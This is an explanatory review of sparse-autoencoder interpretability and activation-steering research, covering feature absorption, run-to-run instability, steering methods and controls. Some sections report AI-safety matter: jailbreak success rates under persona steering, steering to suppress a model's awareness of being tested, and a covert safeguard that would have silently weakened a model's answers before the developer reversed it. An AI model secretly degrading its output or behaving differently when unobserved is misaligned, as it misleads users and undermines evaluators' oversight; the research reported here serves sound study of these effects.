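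The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can contain useful information. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, using either the activations of Gemma 2 9B or an SAE's reconstructions of them. Using the reconstructions lowered the probe's score by only 0.002 on test prompts like those in the training data, but by 0.048 on different datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced this loss only to 0.039. The SAE had discarded information that helped the probe mainly on unfamiliar prompts. Researchers who edit features to change a model's behaviour usually add the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, back to the activation, so that the edit doesn't also remove what the SAE missed.

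### Splitting and absorption

When researchers make an SAE wider, several specific features often replace a general one, which is called feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a small l. Splitting does little harm if people can find all the specific features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which researchers doubled an SAE's width and only a third of the features were new. The others resembled features of the smaller SAE.

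Feature absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe detected its first letter. A different feature, which responded to "short" in all its forms, was active instead. Its decoder direction aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main S feature's did. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction.

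The researchers then tested which features affected the model's answer when it had to name the first letter of "short". Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. Removing everything in that feature except its "starts with S" component made little difference, so the information about the letter S had been inside the "short" feature.

They reproduced absorption in a simulation with four true features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the SAE's general feature stopped activating whenever the specific one was active. The decoder direction of the specific feature became the sum of the two true directions. The same thing happened to the French feature in the earlier example, because SAE training favors fewer active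 features and the specific case can be represented with one instead of two.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and adjusting width and sparsity reduced it but did not eliminate it. A feature that appears to detect deception could therefore fail to activate on particular kinds of deception, and someone who examined only the texts that activate it could not tell.

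Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, to prevent absorption. They choose a series of increasing sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ and require the first m₁ features to rebuild the activation by themselves, then the first m₂, and so on. Leaving aside a minor extra term, the loss adds up the squared errors:

L = Σᵢ ‖h − ĥ₍first mᵢ features₎‖²

Suppose French and recipe are the first two features in the example. They now have to rebuild (3, 4) without the third, so both must be active on French recipes. Adding the third feature, French-recipe, would then overshoot, so it can represent something else instead. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active features. They were also better at isolating and removing chosen concepts, though their reconstructions were slightly less accurate.

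Peng and colleagues argue instead that absorption and splitting may partly go away in SAEs that are wide enough. Their theory predicts that a general feature can disappear as an SAE grows and return once there is room for both the general feature and its special cases, provided the number of active features is well chosen. They tested this on hierarchies of geography, biological species and word prefixes. Recovery at every level of each hierarchy was highest in SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 features, and some general features did disappear and return.

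This seems to conflict with the finding that wider SAEs absorb more, but the two studies are hard to compare. Chanin and colleagues compared only two widths in Gemma Scope, about 16,000 and 65,000, and checked whether a feature failed to activate on particular words. Peng and colleagues looked at how well a feature matched a concept overall, in models that represent whole texts as vectors. It remains to be shown whether very wide SAEs also recover general features in models that generate text.

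### Different features from different runs

Paulo and Belrose measured how much an SAE's features depend on its random starting weights. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They did this once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions, and counted two features as shared if they were paired both times with a similarity of at least 0.7.

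By this standard, SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features had good labels, including one with a score of 0.87 that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another run would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

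Agreement between SAEs was higher for ReLU than for TopK designs, fell as width increased, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in the original Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so matches between them don't independently confirm a feature.

More training data also helps, although the usual quality measures barely reflect it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only slightly worse than the reference at 5 million tokens and nearly as good at 25 million. But in one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*,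 Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which features fail to recur. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature in one SAE reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, partly because the SAEs were narrower and the test compared only decoder directions. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. To allow for this lower activity, the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Deleting the unstable features still did far less damage to the reconstruction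 and to GPT-2's predictions.

The unstable features' directions also lay in much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs often find the same region but divide it differently. The two-dimensional circle of weekdays shows how this could happen, since many different sets of directions can describe the same plane.

These results make instability less serious for a general description of a model. They are less reassuring for someone searching for a particular rare behaviour, because rare features are the most likely to vanish in the next run. Some features recur across training texts as well as random seeds. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that any two shared 26–59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older way of finding the main directions in data, the overlap was usually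 0% and never more than 15%.

### Random networks and random directions

SAE features can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE. In the largest models, these descriptions predicted activations about equally well whether the weights were trained or random. The difference between trained and random networks was clearer in small models.

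This seems to happen because a random transformer still carries information about its input. Every occurrence of "lion" starts with the same vector, and random layers scramble this vector without erasing it, so an SAE can find a "lion" feature that a language model can easily describe. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a fresh random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell to about chance.

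In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks remained tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. An average interpretability score does not reflect this difference, because a feature for a single word can score as well as one for an abstract idea.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a harder test on a trained model. They kept part of the SAE random, rather than the model, and checked whether the SAE still did well on standard tests. In one baseline, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values and only the encoder learned. In another, the encoder directions stayed random. In a third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

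The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched the fully trained ones. For one BatchTopK design, the average score for feature descriptions was 0.88 with soft-freezing and 0.90 with full training. The two also did about equally well on RAVEL, a benchmark for editing single facts. One RAVEL test swaps in feature values from "Tokyo" to make the model say that Paris is in Japan, then checks that the model still gives French as the language spoken there.

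Directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to random ones are only partly random, because training can still choose up to 36% of their squared length, which may be enough to learn a good deal. The strictly frozen baselines did worse. Explained variance was about 0.6 instead of 0.85, RAVEL scores were about 0.6 instead of 0.73, and only about 30% of features with random encoder directions had descriptions that scored above 0.7. So SAE training does achieve something, but the usual tests detect surprisingly little of it. One test uses the single best feature to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and an SAE with random decoder directions could do as well on it as a fully trained one. With over 70,000 features to choose from, some feature will fit almost any concept by chance.

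Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, to check whether SAEs could find them. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining 67% of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three, including Matryoshka, recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of its features are wrong. The test doesn't show how well Matryoshka SAEs deal with absorption, because the artificial data had no general concepts with more specific cases.

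*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise cautions that Matryoshka training does not guarantee that the same features recur across runs. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs cannot work. They suggest requiring every new design to beat the partly random versions.

### From recurring patterns to computation

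An SAE's loss depends only on how well it rebuilds activations and how few features it uses, not on what later layers do with those activations. A stable, well-labelled feature is therefore good evidence of a recurring pattern, but the pattern may reflect only the text, as the "lion" feature in a random network does.

Newer public collections include tools that address the computation more directly. Google DeepMind's second collection, described in the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and contains transcoders as well as SAEs. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of part of a layer from that part's input instead of rebuilding a single activation. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that the collection includes tools spanning several layers and SAEs adapted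 to chat models. The same team has made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because SAE features did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests.

Showing that the model uses a feature still requires an intervention, such as removing the "short" feature. Even then, only the feature's overlap with "starts with S" affected the model's answer. The model's computation of the first letter depended on a direction that the SAE had split between several features, so the "short" feature as a whole was a unit of the SAE's description rather than of that computation.

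## Activation steering: how vectors are built, applied and tested

Researchers use activation steering to find out what a direction does, and developers can use it to change a model's behaviour without retraining. The result depends on how they build the vector, where and how strongly they apply it, and what they measure afterwards.

### Building a steering vector

Most steering vectors come from contrasting pairs of texts. To make a model fill its answers with emojis, for example, one could take 100 questions and write each of them twice, once with an instruction to use many emojis and once with an instruction to use none. The two versions of question i give activations h(xᵢ⁺) and h(xᵢ⁻) at a chosen layer and token, and the steering vector is the average difference:

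v = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) builds a steering vector from the difference in means on matched pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair ask the same question, so the subject matter largely cancels out. Some researchers replace the average with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences vary most.

A steering vector can also come from gradient descent. One keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts v to make a desired output y more likely, by minimising

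L(v) = −log P(y | x, with v added to the activations)

averaged over a set of prompts x. Subramani, Suresh and Peters used this approach in 2022 to make a language model produce chosen sentences. Because training looks only at the output, the resulting vector need not resemble any difference between activations on ordinary texts.

The third source of steering vectors is an SAE. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents can do SAE research, steers with d_f, the decoder direction of feature f. This requires choosing a feature first. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes methods that compare feature activations on contrasting datasets and combine the relevant features into one vector.

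### Which activations to use

The same formula can give a strong vector or a nearly useless one, depending on the tokens that supply the activations. Ye, Ran and colleagues tested this on three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026). They tried to make the models mention a topic such as cats or coffee, adopt a mood or style, refuse requests, or give readable but wrong answers. A language model judged each answer and counted it as a success only if it was readable and showed the behaviour. The table gives average success rates, using the best layers and strength for each combination.

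| Text that supplied the activations | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Ye and colleagues found that the strongest steering vectors came from activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to write. Vectors built from answers alone were the weakest, even though the answers contain the behavior being steered, such as emoji use. The researchers conclude that steering works best with activations that represent what the model is about to do, rather than what the text already contains.

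They tested this explanation on tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. After the model has written "small" as the opposite of "big", it has no more opposites to work out. Vectors from just before the answer steered far better on these tasks than vectors averaged over text that included it. But in an emoji-filled answer, the model is also preparing for the next emoji at many tokens, which would explain why averaging over a prompt and its answer worked fairly well. When they removed the part of these averaged vectors that pointed in the "about to do it" direction, Gemma's success rate fell from 0.521 to 0.305 and Qwen's from 0.527 to 0.334.

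Activations at the end of a prompt also contain information unrelated to the target, such as the wording of the last question. Ye and colleagues therefore ran each prompt a second time without its instruction and examples, and subtracted the activation at the same final token. With simple averaging, this gave a success rate of 0.863 in Gemma and 0.546 in Llama, compared with 0.601 and 0.348 for an ordinary contrast between positive and negative examples. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best settings after seeing the scores. However, the advantage of end-of-prompt activations persisted when they chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another.

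### Adding, removing and clamping

The simplest intervention is the addition introduced earlier, h′ = h + αv. It makes the same change at every steered token, whether or not the concept is already present.

To remove a concept, one can project its direction out of the activation. If v has length 1, the formula is

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0). Then v·h = 3, and subtracting 3v from h gives the new activation, (5, 0) − (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4). Its dot product with v is zero, although other directions may still carry information about the concept.

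Clamping sets an SAE feature to a fixed value. Jørgensen and Hansen first compute the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, then change the chosen feature's activation, decode the edited list and add the error back. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, sets the target to αm_f, where m_f is the feature's maximum activation:

h′ = W_dec z′ + b_dec + (h − ĥ)

Here z′ equals z except that feature f now has the value αm_f. Everything the edit leaves alone cancels out, so the formula simplifies to

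h′ = h + (αm_f − z_f)d_f

Clamping therefore adds a multiple of d_f that varies from token to token. If the target is 8, clamping adds 8d_f at a token where the feature is inactive, adds 2d_f where its activation is 6, and subtracts d_f where its activation is 9. Setting the target to zero removes the feature's contribution.

It is unclear whether clamping works better than adding a fixed amount. Anthropic used clamping in 2024 for Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. In a similar experiment, dlouapre's *The Eiffel Tower Llama* found that clamping made a Llama model mention the tower more without making its text less fluent. It notes that this contradicts *AxBench*'s results for Gemma. *AxBench* also tested a version of clamping that raises a feature to the target but never lowers it, and found no significant difference.

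### Layer, tokens and strength

Researchers usually find a good layer and strength by trial and error. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) reports a search over 224 configurations for making fiction calmer or stormier. It expresses strength as the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer, with values from 0.05 to 0.5. This makes strengths comparable across layers, because a vector that is large at one layer may be negligible at another. Strong steering in the middle layers controlled the prose best but also made it less coherent. Turning a calm passage stormy was easier than calming a stormy one. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the best strength was about half the typical activation length, but the useful range was so narrow that it was hard to find one value that worked across prompts.

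Researchers also have to choose which tokens to steer. Ye and colleagues steered only the tokens the model generated, so the model processed the prompt without steering. Others steer every token or a random selection. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found that steering a larger share of tokens made the text more repetitive and raised its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. Steering fewer tokens required a larger α to have the same effect. Reducing toxicity required steering a smaller share of tokens than expressing an emotion did.

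### A complete example: the Assistant Axis

In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues used a similar method on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to find a direction for the helpful "assistant" character that chat models normally play.

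To build the Assistant Axis, the researchers listed 275 characters, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. Combining these with 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per character. A language model judged how fully each answer stayed in character, and the researchers discarded those that didn't. They averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the remaining answers to get one vector per character, and did the same for answers the model gave as the normal assistant. The axis is the average activation for the normal assistant minus the average of the vectors for fully adopted characters.

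The score v·h can be used to monitor how assistant-like the model's current state is. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the score stayed in the normal range during coding and writing tasks but fell during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted the score well, and requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model assistant-like.

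A low score also moderately predicted harmful behaviour. When the researchers asked the model to play a character in one turn and made a harmful request in the next, the first-turn score correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value. But the angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, and only the demon gave many harmful answers, so the axis measures distance from the model's usual character rather than how dangerous the new character is.

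Steering the models away from the assistant persona made them more likely to take on the identity of the character they were playing. Qwen, when asked its name while playing a debugger, normally replied that it was a language model. Under steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

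The researchers also tested steering towards the assistant on 1,100 jailbreaks that told the models to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time, depending on the model. Steering towards the assistant reduced the success rate considerably, mostly because the models gave harmless answers rather than because they refused. Steering away from the assistant raised it slightly.

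**Limiting side effects.** Adding a vector all the time would also change conversations in which nothing is wrong. Lu and colleagues therefore used activation capping, which acts only when the score falls below a limit τ:

h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

With τ = 4 and a vector of length 1, a score of 1 becomes 4, while a score of 6 stays the same. τ was the 25th percentile of the scores in the original answers, which was close to the assistant's average. Capping had to cover several layers at once to be useful (46–53 of 64 in Qwen and 56–71 of 80 in Llama).

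Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Given the original success rates, roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks would still work. The researchers also used these same tests to choose the layers and limit, so results might be worse on new jailbreaks and other abilities.

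### Stronger steering damages the text

Increasing the strength of ordinary steering makes the concept appear more often, but the model follows instructions less well and writes less fluently. *Steerable by Design* (2026) measured this for difference-in-means vectors in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. It combined the fluency and instruction-following scores using a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

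| Strength | Concept score | Fluency and instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 4 | higher still | 0.04 |

At the highest strength, the judge detected traces of the concept in text that no longer made sense. Measuring only the concept would have made this strength look best. *From Stories to Features* (2026) found the same pattern when steering towards concepts and towards their opposites.

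The arithmetic helps explain the collapse. With the French vector v = (3, 1) and α = 100, activations of (1, 0) and (0, 2) become (301, 100) and (300, 102). Later layers rescale activations before using them, so they receive almost the same input for two very different texts. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) works out the next-token probabilities that a transformer approaches as α grows without limit.

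Steering at moderate strengths can do little damage to fluency. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), which steers a model towards several values at once, average fluency fell only from 4.16 to 3.98 on a five-point scale. But factual accuracy can suffer too. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) examined answers from two Llama models steered with features. The least coherent answers were factually correct 30–35% of the time, and the most coherent 70–90%. The correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.3, so the accuracy of steered text has to be checked separately.

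The trade-off may arise only in models that never learned to work with such changes. *Steerable by Design* also tested a model that had learned during pretraining to respond to a supplied concept. Doubling the strength raised its concept score from 0.37 to 1.31 while lowering the quality score only from 1.30 to 1.19.

### Reliability across inputs

Steering can work well on average and still fail on many inputs. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that some behaviours barely responded to steering, and that even successful vectors had no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause using 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions,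 and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector. Braun attributes the unreliability to behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly.

Braun used seven styles of prompt to build vectors, which had different directions but similar average success. This is compatible with the large differences Ye and colleagues found, because they changed something more basic than prompt style, namely whether the activations came from before or after the behaviour.

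Studies disagree about whether one can predict steering success from the examples alone. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that simple measures of how well the positive and negative examples separate consistently correlated with success in several model families. But *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours between success and the distance between the positive and negative averages. One likely reason is that a large distance doesn't guarantee good separation. Two groups whose averages are 10 apart overlap heavily if individual examples typically vary by 20, while groups whose averages are only 2 apart hardly overlap if examples vary by 0.5.

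Vectors may also fail on new data. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built vectors to make Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Gemma-3-27B less sycophantic about facts, then tested them on 1,024 new claims. Steering did not detectably improve accuracy in any of the three models. It raised the score of the correct answer relative to the wrong one in Qwen3-14B, but lowered it in Gemma-3-27B.

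### Controls

A successful experiment shows that adding a particular vector can change a behaviour. As the earlier sections explained, it doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour in this way. Nor does it show that nothing else changed. A vector meant to correct users' mistakes might make the model contradict everyone, for example. Steering experiments therefore need at least these controls:

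- Random vectors of the same size, since any large disturbance may change behaviour.
- The same vector with its sign reversed, which should have the opposite effect.
- A range of strengths, to see whether the behaviour changes before the text falls apart.
- Measurements of things that should stay the same, such as fluency, accuracy and answers to unrelated questions.

Luo and colleagues applied such controls to the sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so they adjusted the strength of each vector until it had the same effect on unrelated prompts. They measured this effect with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

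KL = Σ_y P(y) log [P(y) / P_steered(y)]

The sum runs over possible next tokens y, and the result is zero if steering changes none of the probabilities. The real vector raised the model's preference for the truthful answer by 4.23 and its opposite lowered it by 3.90, so the direction mattered. But random vectors also raised the preference by an average of 1.12, about 27% of the real effect, and vectors with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real one had 73% of its effect. Beating random vectors therefore showed that the direction was better than most, but not that it was the only direction for truthfulness.

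The researchers also tried a more demanding control. They swapped the positive and negative labels in randomly chosen pairs before averaging, which ought to remove the concept while leaving the rest of the procedure the same. Four of the 320 resulting vectors had a larger effect than the real one, so the real vector failed the test they had specified in advance. But this control can retain much of the concept it is supposed to remove. All four vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the real vector, and a quarter of the 320 had one above 0.5. In the extreme case where every pair has the difference (3, 1), the average after swapping still points along (3, 1) or in the opposite direction, unless it cancels to zero. Rescaling it to full size then restores the original vector or its negative.

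The best check on what the vector did was to test it both when the user was wrong and when the user was right. For each of 64 facts, Luo and colleagues wrote one prompt of each kind. They scored answers from Qwen and DeepSeek in two ways, which gave four comparisons. In all four, steering raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong. In three, it also lowered that score when the user was right, as expected if the vector simply made the model disagree.

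A change in a model's scores is a poor guide to what it will write, since human ratings of the written answers showed a different pattern. In DeepSeek, steering increased correct answers by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and did no detectable harm when the user was right. In Qwen, the gain was under 2 points and could easily have been chance.

### Steering in a released model: Claude Fable 5

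Developers use steering during safety tests, for example to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic also included it among the safeguards for a public model, Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. The company wanted to avoid helping competitors develop frontier language models. According to the original system card, Anthropic's document describing the model and its safety tests, the safeguard would make Claude less effective when someone asked for help developing these models, without telling the user (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Its methods would include changing the prompt, steering vectors or a small amount of fine-tuning. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes more of the card, which adds that Anthropic expected little other effect on the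 model's behaviour.

Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The released version did not increase apparent distress. The card doesn't specify which of the methods caused the failures, so they may not have come from steering vectors.

The secrecy drew immediate criticism from AI researchers and developers because a user could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company apologised on June 10 and promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while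 an invisible one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. The replacement does not weaken Fable's answers. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. When developers send a flagged request to Fable through the programming interface, Anthropic blocks it by default and gives a reason.

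## Why the best direction for detecting a concept may not control it

A direction that detects a concept reliably can still steer poorly, as the probe in *AxBench* does. Part of the reason is arithmetic. In the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", adding the vector used to detect "cat" correctly also removed happiness.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a concept y is +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent, each half the time. A distractor d varies independently of y, with mean 0 and variance 4. The activation has two entries:

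h₁ = y + d

h₂ = d

Only h₁ contains the concept y, and the distractor d often hides it there because d varies more than y. The probe w = (1, −1) computes h₁ − h₂, which equals y, so it is always right. h₂ contains no information about the concept, but the probe gives it as much weight as h₁ in order to subtract the distractor.

We can also use the same vector for steering. If y = −1 and d = 3, the activation is (2, 3), and adding (1, −1) turns it into (3, 2). The second entry is the distractor, so d is now 2, and y is 3 − 2 = 1. The edit raised y by 2, as intended, but it also lowered d by 1. If y stood for French and d for formality, the edit would make the text French and less formal.

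Steering with the difference in means avoids this side effect. The average activation is (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it, so the difference is (2, 0). Adding it to (2, 3) gives (4, 3), where y is 1 and d is still 3. But reading along (2, 0) uses only h₁, which still includes the distractor. When y = 1, the reading has the correct sign only if d is greater than −1. If d is Gaussian, this happens about 69% of the time. The sign is also correct about 69% of the time when y = −1.

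Directions between these two compromise between accuracy and side effects:

| Vector | Correct readings | Change in d if the edit raises y by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 100% | −1 |
| (2, −1) | 84% | −0.67 |
| (2, 0) | 69% | 0 |

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem before language-model researchers did. They train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors, but the sensors with the largest weights are not necessarily the ones that pick up the brain activity of interest. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place. In one of its examples, two conditions differ only in the first channel, yet the best classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight because the noise in the two channels is correlated.

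They call the classifier's weights a filter and the trace that a signal leaves in the data a pattern. For a probe with weights w and score s = w·h, the pattern is

a = Σw / var(s)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The variance only changes the pattern's length, so its direction is that of Σw. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one entry of the activation and the probe's score. In the example, h₁ has variance 5, h₂ has variance 4 and their covariance is 4, so

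Σw = (5 × 1 + 4 × (−1), 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

The formula turns the probe's weights into the direction of the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) derive the same result in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* for any Fisher discriminant, a classifier that corrects the difference in means for variation within each class. A filter and its pattern point the same way if the entries of the activation are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but real data rarely meet this condition.

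A pattern computed from a probe's weights represents whatever the probe detects, even if that isn't the intended concept. If a prompt-injection probe has learned to detect a position in the conversation, multiplying its weights by the covariance gives the pattern of that position.

Jørgensen and Hansen apply this distinction to SAEs. They treat the decoder directions as the features, because encoder directions may include weights that only cancel out other signals. In the example, an encoder would need weights like (1, −1) to detect y, but the decoder would have to write (1, 0). The training objective also supports this choice, because an SAE's decoder is trained to minimise squared error, and Haufe and colleagues point out that a pattern is the vector that rebuilds the data from the filter's scores with the least squared error. But the decoder direction may still combine several concepts,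 as when the feature for "short" also wrote "starts with S".

### What later layers do with the change

The linear example leaves out how later layers use the activation. Suppose they use h₁ − h₂ to read the concept, as the probe does, and nothing in the model uses d. Then (1, −1) is the better steering vector, because when scaled to length 1 it raises h₁ − h₂ by 1.41, while (1, 0) raises it by 1. The difference in means is preferable only if changing d does some harm. If later layers use neither entry, neither vector has any effect. We can't tell which case applies from the covariance matrix, because it describes only the activations at one layer.

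Steering can fail even when the concept is present in the activations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined five families of factual concepts at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B. Non-linear probes could detect all five, but difference-in-means steering had no effect. At that layer, the activations were not yet aligned with the directions that the model's output matrix converts into words.

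Sadeghi and Becker tested which directions real models favour, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a series of directions running from a probe to the difference in means:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ_W is the covariance within each class and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the formula gives the direction of Δμ. As λ shrinks, the formula corrects more strongly for variation within the classes. In the two-dimensional example, λ close to 0 gives the direction (1, −1), λ = 4 gives (2, −1), and a very large λ gives (1, 0).

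They measured how well each direction detected true answers and positive reviews, and how far it could steer the model towards them. Like Luo and colleagues, they matched the vectors by their effect on unrelated text. In all three models and for both concepts, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing was. The result held in 59 of 60 cases when they repeated the test at ten depths in each model.

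For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger steering effect than the plain difference in means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering. They calculated all their directions from the formula, so the results may not carry over exactly to probes trained by logistic regression.

Probes also seemed to transfer between models better than steering vectors did. The researchers used neutral text to fit linear maps between the models' activations. A transferred probe kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance. In 11 of the 12 model pairs, a transferred difference in means kept a smaller share of its steering effect than the probe kept of its performance, although only three pairs gave a clear result by the criteria set in advance.

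### Features that respond and features that produce

An SAE feature's decoder direction shows what the feature adds to the activation, but not whether adding it will change the text. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) therefore score each feature separately for what activates it and what it makes the model write. For both scores, they use the 20 tokens the feature promotes most directly, which they find by multiplying its decoder direction by the model's output matrix.

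The **input score** measures whether the feature responds to those same tokens. The researchers take up to 100 texts that strongly activate the feature and find the token in each text where the feature is most active. The score is the share of these tokens that are on the list of 20.

The **output score** measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to produce the listed tokens. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and the researchers find the listed token that it ranks highest as the next word. If that token has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens and probability p, they compute

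P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is P with the feature strongly amplified minus P without amplification. For a highly ranked token, the factor in brackets is almost 1, so the score is roughly how much amplifying the feature raises the token's probability.

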